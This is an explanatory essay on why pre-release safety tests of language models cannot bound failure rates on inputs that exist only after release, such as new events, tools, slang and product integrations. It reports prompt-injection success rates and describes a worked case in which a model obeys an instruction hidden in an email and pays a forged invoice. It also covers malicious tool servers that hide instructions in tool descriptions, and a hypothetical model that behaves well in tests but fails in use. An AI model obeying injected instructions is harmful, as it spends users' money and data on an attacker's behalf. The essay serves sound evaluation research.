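# Inputs that do not exist until after an AI model is released, and what pre-release tests can say about them

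## What a pre-release failure rate says, and which inputs it leaves out

Large language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They take in text, and often images, files or the output of other software, and produce a reply. Companies run pre-release tests on a new model, meaning any measurements of its outputs made before it is offered to users. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both combine automated tests with red-teaming, in which people try to get round a model's safeguards with misleading instructions, role-play or repeated questioning, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Pre-release tests often produce a failure rate, which is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which the model does a specified bad thing.

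Suppose a company finishes a model in June and tests it on a million conversations, looking for false voting instructions, such as a wrong polling date or a leaflet telling people they can vote by text message. Thousands of the conversations concern elections. The model fails in none of them, and the company releases it in July. The following February, a government falls, the country calls a snap election, and a user asks the model how to vote in it. The test didn't include that question because the election didn't exist in June.

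If the company drew the million clean conversations at random from some pool of inputs, the failure rate on that pool is very probably below about 3 in a million. How much those conversations help answer the February question is a separate matter, though the two are easy to confuse.

### From the training cutoff to the user

Training produces a set of weights, the billions of numbers that determine how likely each possible reply is to a given input. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which reports the company's tests of that model, describes two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge collection of text that ends at the training cutoff, which for Opus 5 is May 2026. Post-training then turns the result into an assistant with particular values and manners. During training, Anthropic saves snapshots, which are copies of the weights at one moment. The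 results in the card come from the final snapshot unless otherwise noted. The card is dated 24 July 2026, so the release came eight to twelve weeks after the cutoff, depending on when in May the cutoff fell.

A model's knowledge can become less reliable months before its training data ends. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on public data through July 2025, but describes the model's knowledge as most reliable only through January 2025.

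A model's weights stop changing at release. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model ID refers to one fixed snapshot, and any update gets a new ID. The software around the weights can still change. Anthropic may alter the router that directs requests, the safety classifiers that screen them or the logic that samples the reply, which occasionally causes small differences in behaviour. If that software also stays the same, the February voter uses the same model, with the same weights, that passed in June.

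Inputs keep changing, but a company can collect some realistic ones before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes moving models from sandboxed research to internal use by employees and then to outside users, with a safety review before each step. Employees provide useful test inputs because they bring real work and unusual requests, but they can't ask about events that haven't happened yet.

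People often confuse the training cutoff with the release date. An election in late June would be new to the model because it falls after the training cutoff, but a tester in July could still write questions about it. The February election is new to the tester too. A reference to it is a deployment-only feature, which is a property that no input available before release has. Later tools, new slang, new groups of users and new products built on the model can also supply such features, and there is plenty of time for them to appear. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists models with cutoffs from August 2023 to January 2026 and cautions that they may lack information about anything later.

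### A rate belongs to a distribution

A model's failure rate depends on the input distribution, which is the set of possible inputs and how often each occurs, in testing or in use. The same model can have very different failure rates on different distributions.

Anthropic (2026) provides a real example from elections. Its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful election requests in a test where each request was a single message. In longer conversations, where another AI model played a user who pushed over several messages, Haiku 5.5 behaved appropriately throughout in 99% of conversations through the programming interface and 98% on the claude.ai website. The measured failure rate on elections was therefore zero, 1% or 2%, depending on the inputs.

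The same model's failure rates vary more widely on prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email. On a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with two government institutes, an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts 7.1% of the time. The rate was 0.2% for coding, 4.0% for tool use and 24.4% for tasks in which the model operates a computer through its graphical interface. Each of these three is a conditional failure rate, meaning the failure rate among inputs that share a given feature. The overall 7.1% is their average, weighted by how often each setting occurs in the benchmark. For a firm that used Haiku 5.5 only for coding, the relevant rate would be 0.2%, but for a firm whose work was 90% graphical, with the rest split evenly between coding and tool use, the average would be about 22%, even though the model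 was the same.

The failure rate depends on the attacks as well as the setting. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models and used it on Haiku 5.5, where fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its attempts succeeded in coding or computer use. At that rate, the chance that at least one of fifteen attempts succeeds is at most 1.5%, far below the other benchmark's 24.4%. Someone who saw only the automated attacker's results would think graphical computer use was much safer than that benchmark suggests.

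A failure rate measured on realistic inputs is more relevant to real use, but it still covers only the inputs that were sampled. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations between users and GPT-5.4 and had the new model write a new final reply to each. This method, called deployment simulation, is meant to predict how an unreleased model will behave in use. The resulting rates describe how GPT-5.5 responds to what people asked GPT-5.4. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. Their sample excluded business accounts, API traffic, OpenAI's coding product and every conversation with a file attached. They ask readers to treat the forecasts as estimates "conditional on the sampled traffic distribution".

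They also tracked misbehaviour rates week by week while one model was in service. At the median across categories, the rate varied more during that model's time in service than between it and its successor. For the categories with the most variation, the reverse was true. Some of the week-to-week variation may come from changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that OpenAI places before a conversation, so it can't all be attributed to users asking different things. Still, the failure rate depended less on which model was in service than one might expect.

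In the February election example, the company wants to know the conditional failure rate for questions about that election. None of its million test conversations contained such a question, so the observed conditional rate is 0/0, which is undefined. A low overall failure rate after release wouldn't show that the conditional rate is low either. If one conversation in 10,000 concerned the election and the model failed in all of those and no others, the overall rate would be only 1 in 10,000, but a billion conversations would still include 100,000 in which a voter got false instructions.

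### Dispositions and triggers

The February failure, if it happens, will not involve any change to the model's weights, so it would be odd to describe it as a change in the model. It is better to say that the model already had a disposition to fail. A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way when certain inputs appear, whether or not they ever have, just as a wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

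Suppose the model has a disposition to make up a polling date whenever a question concerns an election missing from its training data. The model already had that disposition in June, throughout the million conversations, but none of them contained its trigger, the input feature on which the disposition depends.

The trigger may not be the feature that people notice. On the supposition above, any unfamiliar election would have set off the behaviour, though to the voter it will look as if the February election in particular did. A tester could have caught this problem before release by asking about an invented election. But if the disposition depended on, say, the peculiar output of an election-office tool that went live that winter, no June test would have included the trigger. A single failure in February isn't enough to tell which disposition the model has, and even a million passes in June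 can't establish whether it has either.

### Rare inputs, hidden inputs and inputs that do not exist yet

A test can miss an input for several reasons, and the remedies have little in common.

A test may miss an input because it is rare. Suppose a model gives false voting instructions only to people who ask in one regional dialect, and such a question turns up once in 10 million conversations. The chance that *n* random draws all miss an input of frequency *p* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A test of a million randomly drawn conversations therefore has about a 90% chance of missing the question, while a test of 30 million has about a 5% chance. Larger samples solve the problem, but they take so many resources that OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the practical floor of the company's experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages and leaves anything rarer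 to red-teaming and other targeted work.

Fewer draws are sometimes enough. Because replies are partly random, a prompt that passed when someone tried it still has some probability of producing a bad reply. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this probability for every prompt in a small test set. They took the ten highest values, fitted a line to how such values become rarer as they increase, and extended the line to estimate how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger set would be. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse, which concerned requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances, were within a factor of ten of the true figure. This method improves on counting failures because it also gets information from prompts that passed. However, they say explicitly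 that it assumes the test inputs and the later inputs come from the same distribution. They note that a small trial with real users can partly correct a mismatch but does not handle changes over time.

The input may also exist already but be hard to find. For example, a strange string of characters might make the model write the fraudulent leaflet. Ordinary users would almost never type it, so sampling their conversations will almost certainly miss it. Someone who searches for failures on purpose, by hand or with an optimising program, might find it. But as Jones and colleagues point out, an optimiser can search the wrong range of inputs or get stuck before it reaches the worst one. It can also find failures so contrived that they would never occur in use.

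In the week after the announcement, the February question is not hard to find and may be among the most common the model receives. In June its frequency was zero, and with *p* = 0 the chance of missing it is 1 for every *n*, so a billion test conversations would have done no better than a thousand. At first sight, search does no better, since there was nothing to find. Williams and colleagues describe a similar practical limit. They suggest catching rare failures by sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the imbalance afterwards, but concede that even this method would fall short where a new model can do or reach new things and old conversations fail to bring out the risks.

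The question is only a string of characters, so a tester in June could have typed it by luck, and the weights would have responded exactly as they later respond to the voter. But nothing in June distinguished that string from questions about all the elections that might have been called and never were. The tester also couldn't have marked the reply, because there was no polling date for it to get wrong. Marking is a problem only for some failures. If the model abused the user, for example, a grader would recognise it without knowing anything about February. And a guess need not be exact, as long as it matches the real input in whatever respects affect the model's response. So although the June test can't draw on the real inputs, it can include substitutes, and how good they can be is partly an empirical question.

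Pre-release tests can tell us how a model will behave on inputs that do not exist yet only if we have some further reason to think that its behaviour on the old inputs carries over to the new. A large sample is not enough, and neither is a record of searches that found no failures.

There may well be such a reason, since a model that handled thousands of election questions correctly has probably learned something general, and most questions about a new election resemble questions about an old one. The company has seen nothing to suggest that its model will mislead the February voter, and a lack of evidence does not itself suggest that it will. OpenAI's forecasts lend some support to the idea that good behaviour carries over. OpenAI used conversations with one model to predict the behaviour of the next, with months of news and changing habits in between, and reports that the typical forecast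 was off by a factor of only 1.5. However, those forecasts were of rates over broad traffic, and a model could fail badly on a small group of new inputs with little effect on the overall rate. Williams and colleagues themselves warn against reading their results as proof of robustness to sudden jumps in what a model can do.

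## Events, tools, users and integrations that arrive after release

A model's weights stay fixed after release, so anything new has to reach it through its input. The user types only part of that input. Before each reply, software assembles one long text from the system prompt, the conversation so far, descriptions of any tools the model may use, and any results from those tools or from web searches. Some products also add notes from the user's earlier conversations, a feature companies usually call memory.

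News of the February election could reach the model by any of these routes. The user might mention it, or the company might mention it in the system prompt. A search might return a news article, and an election office's tool might return a polling date. A note from January might record that the user has just moved house, which matters only once there is an election to vote in.

The route by which new text reaches the model matters because different people write the text for each route. The company writes the system prompt and can test a new line before adding it, but it has no control over what other people's websites or servers will later contain.

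### Events after the cutoff

Models stay in service well past the end of their training data. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives retirement dates, and *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) gives the release dates of the two oldest models below.

| Model | Training data end | Release | Retirement | Time from end of data to retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | August 2023 | March 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 28 months |
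| Claude Haiku 3 | August 2023 | March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | almost 32 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | September 2025 | 30 November 2026 (planned) | 16 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | not before 1 September 2027 | at least 14 months |

Haiku 3's testers could in principle have asked it about the six months of news between its cutoff and its release, but not about the 25 months after release. Fable 5.1 will be available for less time than Haiku 3 if Anthropic retires it on the earliest date that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* allows, though the company may keep it longer. When people have downloaded a model's weights, they can keep running it indefinitely.

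The gap between cutoff and release has narrowed too. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 as the cutoff for all four models it compares, which came out in September and October. Users get a better-informed model, but testing becomes slightly harder because there is less real news from after the cutoff, which is probably the best stand-in for news from after release. Testers had about ten months of such news for OpenAI's GPT-4o snapshot of 6 August 2024, which had a stated cutoff of October 2023, compared with two months for Fable 5.1.

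Pęzik and colleagues asked more than thirty models about news events from 2021 to 2025. One sample question asks who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. The August GPT-4o snapshot came out four months before the shooting, so no tester could have asked it that question before release.

Every model's prompt included an instruction not to speculate and to write "I don't know" where that was true. GPT-4o declined or avoided answering 99% of the questions about events after its measured cutoff. The figure was 32% for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, and 13% for Google's small Gemma 3 4B. When these two did answer, they were mostly wrong. (The percentages include some events that happened between cutoff and release.) None of the three had a reliable way to get the answers right, so the difference lies mainly in how each model responds when it lacks the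 answer. Ordinary users rarely add such an instruction, so the rates may well be lower in ordinary use.

Some events change the correct answer to a question without changing its wording. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in July 2024, whether a lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers' blood called for action. The model used older and laxer American thresholds and gave no sign that its information might be out of date, although the EU had adopted that figure as its limit in February 2024. The question contains no new word, name or date, so a tester could have asked it in 2022 and marked the same answer correct.

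This case doesn't strictly involve a deployment-only feature, because the event changed the right answer without giving the input any new property. A tester in June 2024 could have caught the error, but only with an up-to-date answer key. If the limit had changed that winter instead, the model would have passed in June and failed in February on the same input.

Web search can help if the model runs one. Pęzik and colleagues warn that a model may not recognise that a question depends on the date, or may get incomplete results. Search can also return later information even when restricted to earlier dates. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo and restricted the results to January to September 2024. One result was dated 14 January 2024 but highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the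 committee announced that October. Websites often update old pages without changing the date.

The ranking of search results also changes. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only with the pandemic. The same model can therefore get different text from the same query in June and in February, even if every page already existed in June.

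A company can give a model information about recent events more directly through the system prompt. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the claude.ai system prompt for a model with a November 2024 cutoff included a statement that Donald Trump had taken office on 20 January 2025. A company can add such a statement at any time, including long after it has finished its tests.

### Why stated cutoffs are imprecise

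A model's knowledge cutoff can be gradual. Claude Sonnet 4.5's most reliable knowledge ends six months before its training data does, and Anthropic gives a five-month gap for Claude Haiku 4.5.

To find the boundary by experiment, Pęzik and colleagues had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports, then kept the 1,713 whose answers they considered too unpredictable to guess. A language model graded the tested models' answers from 0 to 2. The researchers used a statistical procedure to look for dates at which a model's average score dropped and stayed down.

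Claude Sonnet 4 had two such drops, from an average of 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. The second fits Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025. For the first, Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the initial pretraining may have ended in early 2023, with more selective updates afterwards. But the model also declined more questions between the two drops, 47% against 29% before. If a declined question scores 0, as seems likely, the average over the questions it did answer is about 1.75 in both periods, so the first drop could come entirely from the model declining more often. It may have declined more often because it knew less, but we can't tell from the averages.

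Asking a model for its cutoff doesn't help much. Sonnet 4 gave April 2024. gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, but its measured cutoff was September 2023, and Pęzik and colleagues report that OpenAI's stated cutoff was July 2024.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, had already found one reason why a model's knowledge can lag behind the stated date. They took older models whose training data they could inspect and tested which monthly versions of 5,000 much-edited Wikipedia articles, from 2016 to 2023, each model predicted best. The RedPajama models predicted the 2019 versions best, even though they had trained on a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

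This happened because a fresh crawl of the web brings in a lot of old material, including copies of old Wikipedia articles on other sites. Software that removes duplicates often misses copies that differ by a few words, so the models had seen far more of the older text than their stated cutoff dates suggest. Cheng and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023 for tax advice and gets the 2022 tax code.

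A model's training data may also include information from after its stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues asked the August 2024 GPT-4o when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that it had no record of a specific meeting. When they added a system prompt that put its cutoff in November 2023, a month later than the official one, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They concede that this isn't proof, since newspapers were discussing a possible visit that October and the model could have guessed. Still, a stated cutoff may cover only the pretraining data, and a company may collect some of its post-training data later.

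The release date doesn't have this problem, because fixed weights can't contain anything later. But an uncertain cutoff still matters when testers use news from after the cutoff to stand in for news after release, because the model must not have already read it. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a margin of a few months after the cutoff. That would have been easy for GPT-4o, but it would use up the full two months between Fable 5.1's cutoff and its release.

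### Tools that are newer than the model

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared standard for connecting models to outside software. Anthropic published it on 25 November 2024, along with several ready-made servers (programs that offer tools to a model) for systems such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). On 21 May 2025, OpenAI let developers connect the GPT-4o series, among other models, to any remote server that follows the protocol (*New tools and features in the Responses API*, 2025).

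That series includes the snapshot of 6 August 2024. So OpenAI released this model three and a half months before the protocol became public, and connected it to the protocol nine and a half months after release.

OpenAI's *MCP servers* shows what such a connection adds to the model's input, using the example of a server that rolls dice for Dungeons & Dragons. OpenAI's software first requests the server's list of tools. The server returns one tool, "roll", with a short description and a specification of its argument, and the software adds all of this to the model's input. When the user asks for a roll of 2d4+1 (two four-sided dice plus one), the model writes a call to the tool with that expression. The software sends the call to the server and adds the result, 4, to the model's input, and then the model writes its reply.

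The model therefore barely interacts with the protocol itself. It reads tool descriptions and results, much as it does when a developer defines a tool by hand. The main novelty for GPT-4o in May 2025 was the tools that companies such as Shopify, PayPal and Twilio offered through their servers. The similarity to hand-defined tools gives some reason to expect good behaviour in earlier tool tests to carry over.

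Anthropic's announcement hints at the same conclusion. It describes Claude 3.5 Sonnet as adept at building MCP servers, and the later of that model's two snapshots dates from 22 October 2024, a month before the protocol came out. If the training data contained nothing about the protocol, the model must have worked from documentation in its input. However, this is a vendor's claim about its own model, and it comes without figures. Anthropic's staff also created the protocol, so they may have tried drafts of it on their models long before anyone outside could. An interface that one company first encounters after releasing its model can therefore already be familiar to another.

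The people who write the new text are a bigger worry than its format. OpenAI warns that it hasn't verified remote servers, that a malicious server may hide instructions in the tool definitions it supplies, and that a server may change what its tools do without notice. Suppose a bookkeeping server passes every test in June, and in February its owner rewrites the description of one tool. The model now receives an input that wasn't tested, even though the model, the developer's product and the user's request haven't changed.

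A mismatch can also develop within a single conversation. OpenAI's software doesn't fetch the list of tools again while the list remains in the conversation, so if a server starts behaving differently, the model will still be using the old description.

By default, OpenAI asks for approval before any data goes to a server. This limits the damage, but developers can turn the approval step off. Neither company's announcement includes a failure rate for models using tools newer than the models, so the case shows that such inputs arrive but not how often they cause trouble.

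### New words and new users

If a company tests its model only in English and then finds that it misbehaves in Korean, it could have sampled Korean inputs before release, because Korean speakers and text were already available. The same is true of most new groups of users. By May 2025, OpenAI's customers had used its interface to build a market-research agent for private equity and an education assistant. Investors and teachers existed before that, and a tester could have asked some of them for typical requests. But a tester could not have sampled a Korean word that nobody used until after release, or requests from a group that exists only because of a later event, such as the staff of an agency that a new government sets up.

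*KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) measures how well 21 models handle new Korean words. The researchers collected 4,271 coinages and estimated when each first appeared, so that they could score each model separately on words from before and after its cutoff. One example is 갑분싸, which means a sudden awkward silence and combines one syllable from each of three words.

Given only the word, the 13 commercial models correctly defined an average of 34.7% of the earlier words and 11.1% of the later ones. Adding one example sentence raised the figure for the later words to 31.2%. When the models had to choose which of four expressions fitted a gap in a sentence, they got 83.3% right for the later words, only about eight points lower than for the earlier ones. A model can therefore often recognise which word fits a sentence without being able to define that word.

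Some of those later words appeared between a model's cutoff and its release, when testers could still have used them. But where a developer had published no cutoff, Kim and colleagues used the release month instead, so those models give a cleaner measure of performance on words that appeared after release. One of them, the Korean model HyperCLOVA X 003, released in January 2024, defined 35.1% of words from before its release and 7.4% of words from after it. With an example sentence, it defined 31.5% of the later words. The dates are approximate. Where Kim and colleagues could compare them with dictionary-makers' dates, 90% agreed to within a year, so a few of the later words may be older than their assigned dates.

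Not knowing a word isn't a safety failure in itself, since a model can ask what it means. The danger is greater when the word itself is harmful. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies Chinese slang that looks harmless but isn't. For example, "Android" has become an insult for people the speaker considers poor or tasteless, while "Apple" refers to people the speaker considers superior.

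They gave 490 unsafe sentences containing such slang to several moderation services and language models. Google's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, caught 5.9% of them, GPT-4o caught 55.8%, and a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash caught 91.8%. GPT-4o correctly classified 93% of a mixed set of safe and unsafe sentences without such slang, but only 65% of a similar set with it.

Cui and colleagues sorted the slang terms by whether they were familiar to one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, not by date. That model caught 71% of the unsafe sentences with familiar slang and 52% of those with unfamiliar slang. Unfamiliarity probably explains much of this 19-point drop, because if the unfamiliar terms were simply harder, other models should have done worse on them too. GPT-4o's gap between the same two groups was only two points, and DeepSeek-R1 did very slightly better on the terms unfamiliar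 to Qwen2.5-7B. Three other Qwen models had gaps of about seven to ten points, possibly because they had similar training data.

These are failures to detect toxic text, and a model that misses an insult won't necessarily write anything harmful in reply. But companies use classifiers to screen their models' inputs and outputs, and a classifier trained last year has the same trouble with this year's slang.

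Cui and colleagues also trained the small Qwen model to look up suspicious terms on the web. It then caught 94% of the unsafe sentences with slang that the original model didn't know, so search can supply a meaning that is missing from the weights. That figure may overstate how well the method works, because the training and test sentences drew on the same list of slang. A term also made the list only if the top search results revealed its toxic sense, and a new insult has no such results in its first few days.

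Testers can imitate new slang to some extent. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026) describes a test of whether models could use context to work out the meaning of made-up slang terms in tweets about opioids. This is a sensible substitute for testing on words that don't exist yet. A case like "Android" is harder to imitate because the tester would have to guess which ordinary word will acquire a second meaning and what that meaning will be. The model could also plausibly misread such a word in its usual sense.

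### New combinations of familiar parts

A new product can consist entirely of parts that testers have already seen. OpenAI's documentation lists eight built-in connectors, including ones for Gmail, Google Calendar and Dropbox, and its May 2025 announcement names ten popular MCP servers, including those of PayPal, Stripe and Shopify. Testing these 18 services separately takes 18 set-ups, but there are 153 pairs, 816 groups of three and 262,143 possible selections of any size. Most selections don't need their own test because nothing important about them goes beyond what each service does alone, but some failures occur only when two services are used together.

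Suppose a company tests its model with an email tool. Some of the test emails contain a hidden instruction to pay an invoice, and the model tries to obey. It has no way to pay, so the grader records no failure. In a second test, the model has a payment tool but receives only honest requests from users, and the grader again records no failures. A small firm then builds a bookkeeping assistant with both tools, and the model pays the first forged invoice that arrives. The model was disposed to obey such instructions during both tests, but neither test combined a hidden instruction with a way to pay. A grader who counted attempts as well as payments would have caught the problem in the first test.

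If both tools existed in June, a tester could have combined them, so the failure belongs with the rare and hidden ones. The combination is deployment-only when at least one of its parts arrives after release. In an example from OpenAI's May 2025 announcement, a user asks a model to put skin-care pads in a shopping cart, and the model does so through the shop's own server. Before the August 2024 GPT-4o was released, nobody could have tested it in an assistant that connected such a server to a customer's mailbox, although email, shops and carts would not have been new to the model.

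If a model has memory, the parts don't have to be present at the same time. The model can summarise a web page in March, save a sentence from it in a note, and read that note in May during a conversation where it has access to a bank account. A test that starts every conversation from scratch does not include this sequence.

An older model can also receive text from a newer one when a developer switches models partway through a conversation. Anthropic warns developers that earlier models can't read Fable 5.1's thinking blocks, which contain the reasoning it writes before it answers. If the developer carries over the rest of the conversation, the older model still receives Fable 5.1's replies, even though Fable 5.1 didn't exist when Anthropic tested the older model.

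### What testers can make in advance

Testers can write some of this input in June. The date is the easiest part, since they can just type "14 February" in a system prompt. Scheduled events are nearly as easy. Pęzik and colleagues discarded questions about the dates of Cinco de Mayo and Rosh Hashanah because a model could answer them without having read any news. Regular elections are scheduled years ahead, unlike snap elections.

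Testers can often imitate inputs they can't get, for example with a mock tool whose description and results they write themselves. But some inputs depend on decisions that people haven't made yet, so testers can only guess at the details.

A test input can reproduce one feature of a future input exactly and still differ from it in other ways. For example, a test conversation dated February that mentions only last June's news has the right date but little else that will be new in February.

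| What arrives after release | Testers can make it exactly | Testers can approximate it | Testers can do neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | A later date; the name and date of a scheduled event | An invented news report; real news from between the cutoff and release | The content of future news |
| Tools | An interface that its makers have shared in draft | A mock tool with an invented description and invented results | The wording and results of a tool that nobody has designed yet |
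| Language and users | Nothing that is truly new (existing languages and groups are available to sample) | Made-up slang in realistic sentences; people playing a future group of users | The words people will coin, and the meanings they will settle on |
| Integrations | Any combination of products that already exist | Existing products joined to a mock version of a missing one | A combination that depends on the details of a later product and its data |

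## Why tests without a feature do not bound behaviour with it

Suppose that 2% of the model's conversations next February concern the snap election. Write π for that share, *r*₀ for the failure rate on the other 98% of conversations, and *r*₁ for the conditional failure rate on the election conversations. The overall failure rate in use is an average of the two rates, weighted by how often each kind of conversation occurs:

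overall failure rate = (1 − π)*r*₀ + π*r*₁

The June tests give an estimate of *r*₀ if the rest of February's traffic resembles what the testers sampled. They give no estimate of *r*₁, because none of the test conversations concerned the election, so *r*₁ could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The overall rate can therefore be anywhere from (1 − π)*r*₀ to (1 − π)*r*₀ + π. The width of this range is π, however many tests the company runs.

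Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, splits a model's risk in the same way for any trigger that is rare in tests but common in use. In a black-box evaluation, the evaluator sees only the model's outputs, not its weights.

### What a million clean tests leave open

If the true failure rate in June's pool of inputs were *r*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* random draws would be (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For a million draws, that chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 3 in a million, so the 95% upper limit on *r*₀ is about 3 in a million. More generally, the limit after *n* tests without a failure is about 3/*n*. To get a limit on the overall rate, we use this limit for *r*₀ and set *r*₁ to 1, since nothing rules that out.

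| Share of inputs in use with the feature (π) | Limit on the overall rate after 10,000 clean tests | After 1 million | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.0003% | 0.0000003% |
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.0103% | 0.0100003% |
| 2% | 2.03% | 2.0003% | 2.0000003% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When 2% of conversations concern the new election, a million tests without a failure can only bound the overall failure rate at about 2%. This is about 6,700 times the bound of 3 in a million that would apply if no conversation had the new feature. Increasing the number of tests from 10,000 to a billion barely changes the 2% bound.

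A feature can also be present in every input. If a product states the current date in its system prompt, every conversation after release has a later date than any in the traffic the company collected before release. Then π is 1, *r*₀ drops out of the formula, and the tests put no limit on the failure rate. Testers can put future dates in the system prompt before release, but they cannot include next year's news.

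The 2% is an upper bound, which the model would reach only if it misled everyone who asked about the election. Hardly anyone would expect that, but the test results don't rule it out, so anyone who does must have another reason.

Econometricians call limits of this kind worst-case bounds or Manski bounds, after Charles Manski. According to *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025), he and James Robins derived them independently around 1990 for treatment effects. A quantity is "partially identified" when the data narrow it to a range but not to a single value, as with the overall failure rate here, whose range has width π. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces the idea to the statistician William Cochran, who used it in 1953 for surveys with missing answers and then gave it up because the ranges were often so wide.

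Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, show how much an added assumption can narrow the range of possible infection rates. By 6 April 2020, about 0.5% of people in Illinois had taken a test for the virus. With no assumption about everyone else, the range for the state was more than 99 percentage points wide. Manski and Molinari then assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, because the rules at the time mostly reserved tests for people with symptoms or a known contact. Together with an assumption about how often the tests missed an infection, this narrowed the range to between 0.1% and 51.7%.

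A company might make a similar assumption about its model. If its testers used mostly manipulative or harmful requests, it could argue that ordinary questions in February will be easier to handle, so *r*₁ is no higher than the rate in the tests. That would lower the limit on all of February's traffic to 3 in a million. But this assumption has less support than the one about the virus. Doctors left people untested because those people seemed less likely to be infected, whereas the testers in June left out the February question because it didn't exist yet. Its absence from the test is therefore no evidence about how hard it will be.

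Worst-case bounds also leave out some of what a company knows. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) calls Manski's approach principled but objects that reporting only the bounds can miss relevant information, since two quite different data sets may lead to the same bounds. In the 2% row of the table, for example, a company with a billion clean tests has almost the same limit as a company with 10,000, even though it knows much more about 98% of its traffic. It would be more useful to report the limit on *r*₀ separately, with a list of the kinds of input it doesn't cover.

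### Why reweighting the test data fails

Statisticians often correct for a sample that doesn't match the population. Suppose speakers of a regional dialect produce 1% of the test conversations but 5% of the conversations in use. An analyst can weight each conversation by its group's share in use divided by its group's share in the tests, which gives 5 for dialect conversations and about 0.96 for the others. The weighted failure rate will then describe the mixture that occurs in use.

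For the February election, that calculation is 2% divided by zero. Even if someone chose a large weight by hand, there would be no conversation to apply it to.

Reweighting requires that every kind of case in the target population had some chance of entering the sample, a condition statisticians call overlap or positivity. *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference* (2025) states it for applying the results of a randomised trial to a wider population. The condition is Pr(*S* = 1 | *X* = *x*) > 0 for every *x* that occurs in the target population, where *S* = 1 means that a person is in the trial and *X* is the person's characteristics. A question about an election that nobody had called when the tests were run had zero probability of being included in them.

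*Transportability without positivity* (2023) describes two common ways around the problem: researchers can restrict the target population or the characteristics they take into account. A company that restricted the population would make claims only about conversations without new features. Those claims would be honest, but they would not cover the February voter, or any user at all if every conversation has a new date. A company that restricted the characteristics would treat a question about the February election as a question about an election. It would then have thousands of relevant test conversations, but only by assuming that the election's newness makes no difference to the model.

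*Transportability without positivity* instead recommends filling the gap with a simulation based on outside knowledge. In its examples, including one about the take-up of tests for sexually transmitted infections, this gave accurate answers when the researchers had chosen the simulation model carefully. Invented elections and mock tools serve the same purpose in tests of language models, and the accuracy of an estimate of *r*₁ from them depends on how closely they imitate the real ones.

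Without some assumption, an analyst can only fill in the missing cases with the best and worst possible values. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) does this for reviewer-paper pairings whose outcomes can't be obtained from the available data, using the lowest and then the highest score the questionnaire allows. For the February election, the same procedure gives *r*₁ = 0 and *r*₁ = 1, the limits we started with.

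### Two models with the same test results

A cleverer analysis could not get more out of the million conversations. Two hypothetical models show why. Model A answers election questions properly. Model B gives exactly the same replies as Model A to every input available before release, but makes up a polling date whenever a user asks about an election called after release.

In June, the two models produce the same test results. If their replies are partly random, each possible set of results is as likely from one model as from the other. Any analysis of those results, however sophisticated, must therefore give the same verdict on both, and one strict enough to reject Model B will also reject Model A.

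Srivastava gives a mathematical version. Suppose a trigger appears in a share of at most ε of test inputs and at least δ of inputs in use, and let *L* be the difference in average harm between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it. An evaluator runs *m* random tests and uses the results, in whatever way seems best, to estimate the risk in use. For at least one of the two models, the expected error of that estimate will be no less than

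(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

If the trigger appears in 1 in 1,000 test inputs, about 3,000 tests give a 95% chance of including it at least once, and the bound shrinks to a twentieth of its original size. If the trigger never appears in test inputs (ε = 0), the second factor equals 1 for every *m*, so the bound stays at δ*L*/4 however many tests are run.

In the election example, if Model B fails in every election conversation, its overall failure rate is 2%, while Model A's is zero. The evaluator has to give the same estimate for both, so the safest choice is 1%, which is wrong by one percentage point whichever model the company has. Srivastava's general formula gives a somewhat weaker bound here, guaranteeing only that the error is at least half a point.

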